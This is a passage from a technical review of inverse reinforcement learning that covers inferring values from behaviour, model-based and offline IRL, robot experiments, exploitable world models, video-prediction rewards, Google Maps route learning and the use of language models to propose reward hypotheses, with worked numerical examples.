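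- keep some of the values, perhaps those they would have come to hold anyway.

De Font-Reaulx's formula supports the second response if the person's explanation is correct. If honesty matters only because it pleases the ghosts, its impact becomes zero when the person stops believing in them. The first response makes sense if the person also valued honesty for its own sake and the ghosts were mainly a way of explaining that. An observer can't tell these cases apart while the person still believes in ghosts, because honesty and pleasing the ghosts always go together. Waiting to see what the person does may not settle it either, because in Demski's example they don't trust their first reaction and want help thinking it through. An assistant that took this reaction as their true values would ignore that request.

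### Looking for a person inside a learned world model

Even if the AI uses its own model, that model may contain a detailed representation of the person. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal by three researchers in a 2022 training programme under Wentworth, applies IRL to this representation. A world model is first trained only to predict observations. One program then searches the model for the operator, the person whose values the AI should serve, and estimates the operator's policy. Another program infers a utility function from that policy, and a planner looks for actions that lead to high utility according to the world model.

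The main advantage over ordinary IRL is that the world model can draw on psychology, neuroscience and knowledge about other people to predict what the operator would do in situations nobody has observed. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because even a complete policy does not determine what someone wants. The proposal deals with this by assuming that the operator is good at getting what they want and that their utility function is simple. It gives each utility function U a weight:

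P(U) ∝ 2^g(π, U) × 2^−K(U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The other exponent, g, measures how capable the operator's policy π looks if U is what they want. It is −log₂ of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. If one random policy in 64 does at least as well as the operator's, g is 6, and if one in 1,024 does, g is 10. A utility function with a g of 10 is therefore twice as probable as one with a g of 6 whose shortest program is three bits shorter.

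This rules out the theory that the operator is trying to achieve the opposite of what they seem to want. Almost any random policy would achieve that opposite goal at least as well as theirs does, so g is close to zero. But a utility function that rewards the operator for doing exactly what they do would make them look perfectly capable, so only its complexity counts against it. The researchers hope that the formula will treat people's mistakes as a lack of capability instead of adding exceptions to the utility function. They expect to need experiments to find the right balance between capability and simplicity.

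The three researchers implemented only a very small example and list serious objections to their own plan. Nobody knows how to identify all the computations that a neural network represents, even in principle. The search might pick out a chess program or even a thermometer instead of a person, because either could look more capable and have simpler goals. If the network's concepts differ from ours, the simplest utility function in its terms may be a strange one. The world model might also contain agents with goals of their own. One of the researchers came to think that the main problem with the approach was the risk that parts of the system would develop the wrong goals.

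In a further objection, one reader argued that the system should model people as they want to be modelled, using what it has inferred about their preferences to decide how to represent them. The most accurate model for planning might then differ from the one people would accept as a fair account of their values. The researcher who replied liked the idea but did not know how to formalise it.

Another reader pointed out that an AI may stop learning if it treats its current estimate of someone's values as the goal. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Miriam wants a shot. Giving it to her is worth +10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, so giving it without asking has an expected value of 2. Asking first and following her answer has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, if the answer counts as evidence about what she wants. But an assistant that keeps scoring every shot at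 2, whatever she says, would value asking at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it would give the shot without asking.

### Values that are not means to anything

All these proposals assume that a utility function can represent what people care about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree with de Font-Reaulx that a ranking of outcomes leaves out why people prefer one to another, and that observers need those reasons to predict preferences in new situations. They also find that AI researchers use "reward" for several different things, including intrinsic desirability and instrumental value. But they think people's reasons involve much more than cause and effect.

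Suppose Miriam promised a dying friend that she would tend a grave nobody else visits. Keeping this promise has few consequences, so the formula has to assign nearly all of the promise's value to r. It then doesn't help predict how she would feel about a promise to return a book. A person could easily predict this because both cases fall under the concept of a promise, even though neither is a means to the other.

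De Font-Reaulx could reply that Miriam places intrinsic value on keeping promises, and that tending the grave and returning the book are two ways of doing it. The formula would then still hold, but the observer would have to work out which actions count as keeping a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such judgements can be complex. To decide whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to infer what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. They suggest that language models may have learned roughly how people use many of these concepts, and that researchers could build this knowledge into more structured models of human thinking.

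They also doubt that people can always compare their values on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option but still not consider them equally good. If the options were equal, a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice, but here it might not. A formula that gives each option a single number cannot represent this.

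As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which people evaluate their options separately by each concept that matters to them, combine these evaluations where they can, and then decide. De Font-Reaulx's causal reasoning could still help in the first stage. An observer could predict how moving abroad would affect someone's income and their freedom without having to add the two together.

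Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some values lie in how people divide up their options, and that nobody can derive these values from rewards and expectations. In the main example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. That question can lead her to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

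The designer of a machine that escapes from hedge mazes could choose the most useful way to divide up the maze based on the goal, the environment and the amount of computation required. The division would then reflect only the machine's goal. Aronowitz argues that the ways people divide things up also have other sources. In one study, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone in a video changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Old divisions may also persist because updating memories takes effort. Aronowitz knows of no study testing whether past values survive this way, as they do in Masha's case.

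The examples are good evidence that an observer needs to know how someone divides up their options, since an observer who knew Masha's rewards and beliefs exactly could still predict the wrong lunch. The examples are weaker evidence that the division is itself a value. Aronowitz also describes Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes, although he knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds if he kept overlooking such things. But if an assistant reminded him about coatings and he immediately chose a coated window, it would be simpler to conclude that he cared about birds all along and had forgotten to consider coatings.

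## Planning inside a learned model of the environment

To test whether a candidate reward explains someone's behaviour, an observer has to work out what an agent with that reward would do. At the pond this takes a few lines of arithmetic, because a table gives the transition law. Nobody has such a table for a robot arm or a car in traffic. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, point out that conventional IRL methods require either a fully known transition law or extensive trial and error in the real environment, which can be costly. With a learned environment model, most of that trial and error can happen in simulation.

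### The loop

Most methods of this kind guess a reward, plan for it, compare the result with the demonstrations, adjust the reward and repeat, as the basic maximum causal entropy algorithm does. Unlike that algorithm, they first fit an environment model to recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and then plan and run the agent inside that model.

Suppose an observer sees that 3% of March walkers cross the ice, and knows that the shop is worth 10 to them but not how much they mind falling in. The ice held in 80 of 100 recorded crossings, so the model gives it an 80% chance of holding. The observer first guesses that the reward for falling in is 0. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, a simulated walker with this reward crosses 16% of the time, and so falls in far more often than the real walkers do. The observer lowers this reward to −5, and the simulated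 walker crosses 7% of the time. At −10 it crosses 3% of the time, which matches the real walkers, so the observer stops adjusting the reward.

In principle, the planning step should use the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment, as *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. The methods below use a model of the environment itself, which is right only if the demonstrator knows how the environment behaves.

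### When no new trials are possible

Experiments in medicine and driving can hurt people, so an observer may have to work offline, from a fixed set of records. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, by Zeng and colleagues, applies the loop to this case. Their method, Offline ML-IRL (ML stands for maximum likelihood), uses a few expert demonstrations and fits the environment model to a much larger set of transitions from agents of varying skill.

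The records cover some states and actions well and others hardly at all, and the model's predictions are unreliable where records are thin. To allow for this, Zeng and colleagues train several neural networks on the transitions, each of which predicts a spread of possible next states. Where the predicted spread is wide, the method applies a penalty, so the simulated agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

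r(s, a) + U(s, a) + entropy of the policy in s

Here r is the current estimate of the reward, and U is a negative number whose magnitude is greater where the model is less certain. Finding the best policy for every new reward estimate would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between small improvements to the agent's policy and small adjustments to the reward.

The algorithm maximises an approximation to the log-probability of the expert's actions. Zeng and colleagues prove that the approximation is off by at most

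[ γ C / (1 − γ) ] × average error in the model's transition probabilities

where C is a constant and the average covers only the states and actions that the expert visits. The model therefore has to be accurate where the expert goes, not everywhere. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many recorded transitions.

This guarantee concerns only how well the inferred reward predicts the expert's actions, so it doesn't help choose between rewards in the feasible set.

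The experiments used three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Each row below gives scores as a share of the expert's, after five demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The middle columns differ in the source of the transitions for the environment model.

| Robot | Moderately skilled agent | Everything an agent did while learning | Mixture including expert data | Copying the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
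| Halfcheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% | 80% |
| Walker2d | 74% | 74% | 78% | 43% |

The method did best when the transitions covered the places an expert visits, as the theory predicts. It beat all its competitors on two robots but never came first on the hopper. There, it did worse than plain copying with the first kind of data. Its advantage over copying grew when there was only one demonstration. On the halfcheetah with the mixed data, it still reached 89% of the expert's score, while copying fell to 23%.

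Zeng and colleagues also used the reward they had learned with the mixed data to label the transitions in the learning agent's records. A planner trained on those labels did about as well as one that had learned its reward directly from those records. The robots and their physics stayed the same, so the result shows only that the reward carries over to different data from the same environment.

The penalty also affects the inferred reward, because the simulated agent acts on the sum r + U and the demonstrations determine at most that sum. Suppose the model has few records of the path at the pond and U is −2 there. Real walkers face no such penalty, so to reproduce their choices the algorithm has to raise the path's reward by 2 or lower the reward for crossing by 2. A planner that keeps the same penalty will act sensibly. But if someone later fits a better model and drops the penalty, the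 planner values the path at 11 in January instead of 9, and goes round when it should cross.

Yue and colleagues build caution into the reward itself. Their method, CLARE, lowers the reward for what the agent does in the model and raises it for recorded behaviour, giving extra weight to actions that are well covered by the data. They worry that a learned reward could mislead the agent in states the demonstrations never covered, and a low reward there keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. As a guide to what the demonstrator wants, however, this reward is biased against unfamiliar states. A lane that nobody has recorded gets a low reward even if walkers would like it, and a good map of the lane would not correct this.

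Yue and colleagues report that CLARE made large gains over earlier methods, but it did badly in most of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons. On the halfcheetah, it reached 5% of the expert's score even with the mixed data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that when expert demonstrations are few, CLARE imitates the whole data set, including its mediocre parts.

Offline methods can work without simulation. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the computation and instability of IRL to alternating between reward and policy updates, so they remove that loop. They first train a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through small corrections. Each correction moves towards actions the expert is more likely to take. Under maximum entropy, the soft Q value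 rises in the same direction, so the method can reconstruct Q from the corrections, then the soft state values, and then the reward from the Bellman equation. On four sets of simulated tasks, it trained two to three times faster than the fastest competitor in most settings, and recovered rewards about as well or better.

The corrections show only how Q varies between actions in the same state, so the method has to estimate a separate offset for every state. One demonstrator's choices can't determine these offsets, which correspond to the free state values in Cao and colleagues' formula, so estimating them requires further assumptions.

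### Learning on a real robot

When trials are possible but slow, a learner can improve its environment model during the trials. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robot arms. Its system, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks and 10 to 15 demonstrations of a task, which people produced by steering the arm. MPAIL2 receives only the resulting observations, which in most tasks are camera images and the arm's joint positions and speeds. It does not receive the operator's commands or a score for success.

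MPAIL2 trains five networks together. An encoder compresses each observation into 512 numbers, and a dynamics network predicts how an action will change them. A reward network scores each change from one moment to the next. A value network estimates the total reward to come, and a policy network proposes short sequences of actions.

To choose an action, a planner samples 512 plans, each seven steps long, or about two-thirds of a second of movement. It runs each plan through the dynamics network and adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state. It then samples new plans close to the best ones, and the robot acts after five rounds. The robot stores what happened, and all five networks learn from the stored experience.

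Training raises the reward network's scores on transitions from the demonstrations and lowers them on transitions from the robot's own history. Researchers call such a reward adversarial because the robot tries to earn high scores while training lowers the scores its transitions receive.

Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2 with a version that had no planner and another that had neither a planner nor a dynamics network. They also tested a diffusion policy that copied the operator's commands, and RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that received both the commands and a reward. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, using the best saved version of each learner in all but one column.

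| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | No planner | Copying | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick up a block and place it past a line | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Push a block, one outside camera only | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

The version without a dynamics network never succeeded on the real robots. MPAIL2 learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes, including the time a person spent putting the block back. After about ten minutes it had learned to retry missed grasps, whereas the copying policy often carried on with an empty gripper.

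The results from the best versions make the method look better than it is, because the researchers picked those versions afterwards using success labels that a user would not have. The final version pushed blocks less reliably than copying did. RLPD's scores of zero are also weak evidence of how it would perform with more time or a pre-trained encoder. Han and colleagues present the comparison as a test of efficiency with few trials, and the evidence on efficiency is strong.

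### What carried over between tasks

Han and colleagues next took robots that had learned to push a block in one direction and used new demonstrations to train them to push it in the opposite direction. The best transferred version succeeded 90% of the time after 20 minutes, while training from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. For picking and placing in the opposite direction, the best transferred version reached 94%, against 53% from scratch. The final versions showed less benefit from transfer. They succeeded 64% of the time at pushing, against 80% from scratch, and 47% of the time at placing, against 43% from scratch.

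So far, transfer has meant planning in one environment with a reward taken from another. In this experiment, the robot had to learn a new reward, because the old one favoured pushing the block the wrong way. In a further test, Han and colleagues kept only the encoder and the dynamics network and restarted the reward, value and policy from scratch. The benefit was about the same, so the robot had mostly carried over knowledge of how arms and blocks move.

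The experiments measure only what the robot does, so they can't show whether MPAIL2 found the right reward in the feasible set. There is also reason to doubt that it would. Han and colleagues note that the reward converges to a meaningless constant if training compares the demonstrations only with the robot's latest behaviour. MPAIL2 avoids this by comparing them with everything the robot has done, but the reward then depends partly on which mistakes the robot happened to make.

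They checked whether the learned reward was higher in episodes where the block ended up nearer the goal, and found a strong correlation. But networks with random, untrained weights gave correlations about as strong, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. The only difference was that the direction of the correlation was random without training and right every time with it, which is much weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests.

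### Why a world model steadies the reward

An adversarial reward keeps changing while the robot tries to maximise it, so training can break down. Han and colleagues give three reasons why a world model helps.

Training the encoder and the dynamics network only to predict observations limits what the reward can respond to. The reward can distinguish demonstrations from the robot's behaviour only by features that the robot's own experience supports. In a simulated version of block pushing, Han and colleagues let the reward and value networks reshape the encoder too. In four of five runs, the encoder then gave nearly the same output for every demonstration during part of the training, which left the reward with nothing to distinguish. The average number of successes fell from 244 to 100.

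Multi-step predictions should also help, because the value network and the policy can account for a changed reward several steps ahead at once. Han and colleagues found that the policy fell further behind when the reward changed faster, but they did not determine how many prediction steps it needs to keep up.

The planner searches again at every step using the current reward, so it can respond to a change in the reward before the policy has learned from it. After 200 rounds of training in simulation, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with the planner and 36% with the policy alone. By round 500, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. The reward had settled by then, and the planner was averaging its best plans, which produced a plan worse than the best one. The planner therefore makes learning more stable while the reward is changing but can reduce performance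 afterwards.

### How a planner exploits the model's mistakes

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can score highly because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 100 routes are all truly worth 9, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The route with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 11.5, but choosing it will still yield only 9. Ha and Schmidhuber described this problem in their 2018 paper *World Models*, in which a controller practised inside a learned copy of a video game. They expected the controller to find tricks that worked only in the copy. To make such tricks harder to find, they had the model predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one.

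*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem exactly. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true transition law, and Ĵ(π) for the same quantity under the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, the model ranks some pair in the wrong order. The paper proves that if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or treats them all as equal.

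A small example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose there are two ponds, and crossing the ice instead of going round gains a walker 0.8 at the first and 0.4 at the second. The model estimates the first gain correctly but puts the second at 0.5. It then ranks always crossing the second pond (0.5) above crossing the first pond 55% of the time (0.44), although the true value of always crossing the second is only 0.4. Choosing the wrong policy of the two loses only 0.04, and neither is the best one available. The theorem proves that some pair of policies is in the wrong order, but it doesn't imply that a planner will choose badly or lose much. The paper also defines a weaker standard that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a model can meet it.

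In IRL, errors in the learned model also distort the inferred reward. If the model wrongly lets a simulated agent walk through a wall, the agent will take a shortcut that the demonstrator didn't take. The algorithm can adjust only the reward, not the model, so it reduces this mismatch by lowering the reward for whatever is behind the wall.

Suppose the observer had recorded only 20 crossings of the pond, and the ice happened to hold in 18 of them. The model now gives the ice a 90% chance of holding instead of 80%. To explain why so few March walkers cross, the observer has to solve 9 + 0.1x = 6, which makes falling in worth −30 instead of −10. With this reward and this model, the simulated walkers behave exactly like the real ones, so comparing the two does not expose the error. But if someone uses the reward with an accurate model on a day when the ice is 97% safe, the planner goes round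 the pond when the walkers would cross it.

Errors also build up over a plan. Han and colleagues tested MPAIL2 on real-robot recordings it had not trained on, comparing the rewards it predicted with those it assigned to the actual observations. The typical error grew from 7% of the normal variation in reward at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps, where its plans end.

### Repairing the model

The usual defence is to keep the agent away from places where the model is unsure, as Zeng and colleagues do. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that this gives up much of the benefit of a model, which is being able to plan beyond the data. They propose correcting the model by asking people which of two predicted events is more realistic. This takes less skill than demonstrating expert driving, which few people can do, because almost anyone can see that a car should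 not pass through a wall.

Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model gives to a short sequence of events σ. The method assumes that people prefer the first of two sequences with probability

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp( ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁) ))

and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Researchers already use this formula to learn rewards from preferences, with a reward in place of ℓ. The question put to people has to change as well. In one example, a simulated agent reaches the end of a maze in three steps by clipping through a wall, while an honest route takes seven. Someone asked which attempt is better at the task might choose the short one, and the reward would then encourage the cheating.

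Learning a model from preferences alone requires a lot of data. In simple puzzle worlds, it took about a million answers to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and uses most of its questions on situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. With 1,600 answers, the model's accuracy in predicting transitions in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In 20-by-20 mazes the gain was smaller, from 87.9% to 94.9%. RENEW also improved the model in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, where evenly spread questions made it worse.

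Bhamidipaty and colleagues got all their answers from a computer program that knew the true transitions, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with human judges. They measured the model's errors and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner exploited the model less or whether an observer inferred a better reward from it.

Human judges could also put their own false beliefs into the environment model. The visitors who arrive at the pond in March believe that the ice holds 99 times in 100, so they would call a safe crossing more realistic than a fall. A planner using the resulting model would then send them across. People can reliably spot mistakes about walls, which is the kind of error RENEW targets, but they are much less reliable about probabilities they have had no chance to learn.

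### Video prediction as a reward

A predictive model can also supply the reward itself. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the next frame in videos of experts. Their method, VIPER, then rewards an agent at each step with

log p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The agent gets more reward when its behavior looks like what an expert would do next. It needs no record of the experts' actions and no task reward. A bonus encourages variety, which matters because the most probable sequence can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, even though that will almost never happen.

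Across 28 simulated tasks, agents trained this way came close to expert performance on movement tasks and Atari games. On robot arm tasks they beat agents trained on the true reward, which arrived too rarely to learn from. VIPER also worked for one combination of robot arm and task that was missing from the video model's training data. The training videos showed a Franka arm doing many other tasks, but only a different arm doing a task with a saucepan. An agent controlling the Franka arm still learned the saucepan task from the model's rewards.

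The reward measures how predictable the frames are to a model trained on expert videos, and this caused some failures. In the expert videos of the game Pong, the opponent never scores, so when the opponent did score, the frames were unfamiliar to the model and the agent began to behave erratically. Hiding the scoreboard helped. In the robot arm videos, consecutive frames were nearly identical, so an arm that stayed still earned high rewards until Escontrela and colleagues used only every fourth frame. They also warn that where events are random, the agent may prefer states that are easy to predict.

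A frame can be probable because experts aim for it or because the environment makes it likely, and VIPER does not separate the two. In January, 54% of walkers cross and the ice breaks once in 100 crossings, so the reward for a frame of someone in the water is log(0.0054), or about −5.2. That number mostly reflects how rarely the ice breaks, and would be nearly the same if the walkers didn't mind getting wet. If nothing is random and each action leads to a different frame, the frame's probability is the probability that the expert takes that action. VIPER's reward, without the bonus, is then the log-probability reward that Lazzati and Metelli defend as an average over the feasible set. That reward can lead a planner to choose the wrong action when the environment changes.

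## Scaling to large problems and to people in general

Computation and data limit how large a problem an observer can handle. Most IRL algorithms have to plan again after every small change to the reward, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment, and they may also need a great many demonstrations. Handling larger problems also doesn't by itself broaden the values learned, since even an algorithm that can handle every road in the world learns only what people want from roads.

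### Planning less often

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitating someone should be easier than solving their problem from scratch, yet IRL solves the harder problem repeatedly. They propose a way to reduce this work. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the inefficiency with a tree of possible paths. If a demonstrator turns left at 20 forks in a row, their route is one of just over a million. Even if the current reward is high on that route and low everywhere else, a standard learner has to try every route to find it.

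Swamy and colleagues use the states the demonstrator visited to shorten this search. A learner could start at the last fork, try both turns, then start one fork earlier, and so on, which takes 40 trials. In theory the speedup is exponential, and their method was also much faster on simulated control tasks. But it requires starting the learner partway along a route, which is easy in a simulator and often impractical with a real robot. The method also saves time by not exploring states the demonstrator didn't visit, so it suits imitation better than transfer, where a planner may have to go to such states.

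Economists faced the same computational problem decades earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* compares their methods. John Rust's 1987 method solves the whole planning problem for each guess at the reward. It uses data efficiently, but the computation becomes infeasible as the number of variables describing a state grows. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method estimates how often people choose each action and infers the values from those frequencies. It takes little computation, but it needs enough data to estimate the frequencies in every kind of state.

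Newer methods skip the transition law and update their value estimates directly from recorded steps, which can make the estimates badly wrong. In the lecture note's example, the first of two states always leads to the second, which leads back to itself. There is no reward anywhere, so both true values are zero. Suppose an algorithm uses a single number θ to estimate the first state's value as θ and the second's as 2θ. With a discount factor of 0.99, each record of the first state pulls its estimate towards 0.99 × 2θ, almost twice its current value. If 99% of the records come from that state, any estimate other than zero keeps moving further from zero.

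Another approach calculates how the best policy would shift if the reward changed slightly, so the algorithm doesn't have to plan again. The exact calculation uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this matrix with a compressed approximation and tests the method on small control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Chen and colleagues' loop-free method avoids the calculation altogether.

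### How much data the theory asks for

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that an observer estimating the whole feasible set needs a number of observed choices at least proportional to the number of states, because the demonstrator's choice in one state need not reveal their choice in another. This holds even if the demonstrator always makes the same choice in a given state, the observer can ask for a choice in any state, and the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of a few known features.

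They score one candidate reward at a time instead of estimating the whole set. The score is the gap between the best possible total under that reward and the total the demonstrator achieves. In January, a walker who always takes the path earns 9 under the true reward when 9.8 was possible, so the gap is 0.8, and an observer who tolerates gaps of up to 1 would accept the reward. When the features are known, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states. The ambiguity remains, though, and the all-zero reward still passes.

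An observer who doesn't know the transition law has to pay for exploration as well. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in the hardest environments, learning the feasible set takes a number of samples of order

H³ S² A / ε²

for S states, A actions, trips of H steps and an error of ε. Lazzati and colleagues find that their easier task also needs a number of exploratory trips that grows with S² when there are no features to help. With 200 million states, S² alone is 4 × 10¹⁶. But these bounds allow for actions that could lead almost anywhere. On a road network, each turn leads to one known road, and a map lists them all.

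### Every road in the world

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) takes advantage of this. Its environment has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are turns. The map supplied the transition law, so the researchers only had to learn the reward. They trained on 110 million recorded trips and tested on 10 million later ones.

Driving trips crossed about 100 stretches of road on average, so the training data contained roughly 10 billion choices. A driver's choice at a junction depends on the destination, and there are 40 quadrillion pairs of current road and destination. An algorithm that learned a separate policy for each destination would have data on almost none of them. A reward for each road applies whatever the destination is. Google can therefore calculate the rewards once, store them, and use an ordinary route search to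 answer each request.

To make training feasible, the researchers divided the world into regions and learned a reward for each. They also merged each road that had only one exit with the road it led to, and split up the busiest junctions. These changes made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Training the final model still took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster.

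The Receding Horizon Inverse Planning algorithm combines careful planning with planning that takes less compute. It first finds the best route to the destination from every road under the current reward. It then works backward with the soft Bellman equations for H steps, so that the simulated driver weighs all routes over the next H turns and takes the single best route after that. Setting H to 0 gives optimal choice, setting it to 1 gives Boltzmann choice, and removing the limit gives maximum entropy. The best value of H was 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

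*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mainly measured how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the driver took. This is a strict test, because one different side street counts as a miss. Worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24%. The paper calls both gains global, but the study had no worldwide data for two-wheelers and measured their gain in some or all of nine test cities.

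Results for drivers in the nine cities show where the gain came from:

| How the route was chosen | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% |
| Learned reward, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Learned reward, neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Learned reward, separate number for every road | 49.3% |
| Learned reward, network plus separate numbers | 50.3% |

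The choice among behaviour models that allow for mistakes made little difference. With the last kind of reward, maximum entropy reached 50.1% and Boltzmann choice 49.9%, while optimal choice, which doesn't allow for mistakes, reached only 46.8%. More than half of the improvement over the baseline needed a separate number for each road, which is no use for roads that haven't opened yet. Rewards learned in one city also predicted routes less well in the others. The study is therefore strong evidence that a reward can carry over to new trips on known roads, but much weaker evidence that it can carry over to new roads.

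Some of the numbers don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the algorithm gave it a large bonus. In Spokane, the map showed a way through that was blocked by posts, and the algorithm gave it a large penalty. Both adjustments improved the suggested routes, but they compensate in the reward for errors in the environment model. If someone later corrects the Nottingham map, the leftover bonus will make that road look better than it is.

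The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. A driver who simply followed the app's directions would appear to prefer whatever route it suggested. This probably favoured the old baseline in the comparison, so it doesn't explain the gain, but it makes the inferred reward a less direct guide to what drivers want.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) still use the Google study as their example of large-scale industrial work in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice with a literature search up to August 2026. They find that methods now exist for learning from incomplete GPS records and for generating whole daily schedules, but that evidence remains limited on transfer between road networks and on what happens when a city actually introduces a toll or closes a road. They also warn that a flexible reward can fit almost any choice, whatever the reason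 for it. A driver who avoids a toll road may care about the money, have to drop a child at school first, or not know that the road exists.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

To interpret that driver correctly, an observer needs to know that schools have starting times and that parents care about them. Data on routes does not contain this information, but large language models have learned from a vast amount of writing in which people describe what they want and believe. Researchers have begun to use these models in IRL.

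One use is to propose candidate goals. Earlier Bayesian methods typically chose from a short list of goals that a researcher had written in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead expresses each hypothesis about a demonstrator's intent as a small Python program, which can include subgoals, the order of steps and limits on movement. A planner then tests how well each program explains the demonstration, allowing for imperfect planning. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward function as code. The system keeps the versions that best explain the expert's behaviour, asks for variations on them, and repeats. The researchers report accurate rewards for simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and tasks on an Android phone.

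A person can read such code and see whether it rewards reaching the shop or reaching the fork in the path. The January walkers' choices fit both programs equally well. A language model would probably propose the shop first, because people write about going to shops far more often than about visiting forks in paths. The model therefore supplies some of the assumptions about likely goals that Armstrong and Mindermann argued no amount of observed behaviour can provide.

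These assumptions can mislead an observer about unusual people, and how quickly observations correct the error depends on the situations in which people are observed. Suppose the walkers belong to a cold-water swimming club and enjoy falling in as much as reaching the shop (+10), but the observer starts with a language model's estimate of 99 to 1 odds that they would hate it (−10). With Boltzmann choice and β = 1, 73% of the swimmers cross in January, compared with 69% of ordinary walkers. The observer would have to watch about 1,100 swimmers on average before it was equally likely that they enjoyed falling in and that they hated it. In March, when the ice often breaks, 73% of the swimmers still cross but only 5% of ordinary walkers do, so about three swimmers are enough.

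Language models can also estimate how likely an action is. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers a person's goal together with their beliefs about where things are. If the person sees an object in a cupboard, the program updates where they believe it is. A language model then estimates the probability of each action given a goal and a belief, and the program multiplies these probabilities over time. This keeps what the person believes separate from what is true, which might not happen if a language model were just asked what the person wants.

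However, small errors in the estimates can add up. Suppose each action favours the true goal by 1.2 to 1, but the language model estimates 1.2 to 1 against it. After ten actions, the odds should be about 6 to 1 in favour of the true goal, but the program will put them at about 6 to 1 against. The program becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it observes more actions.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

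Language models can also be the demonstrators. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the language model is trained to increase that reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that this reward is opaque and suggests using IRL to reconstruct it.

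In some respects this is easier than inferring a person's reward. Training usually penalises the model for moving away from the version that existed before, called the reference policy μ. Chen and colleagues give the general form of the solution. If we treat a whole answer as one action, it becomes

reward of an answer = ε log [ π(answer) / μ(answer) ] + a constant for each prompt

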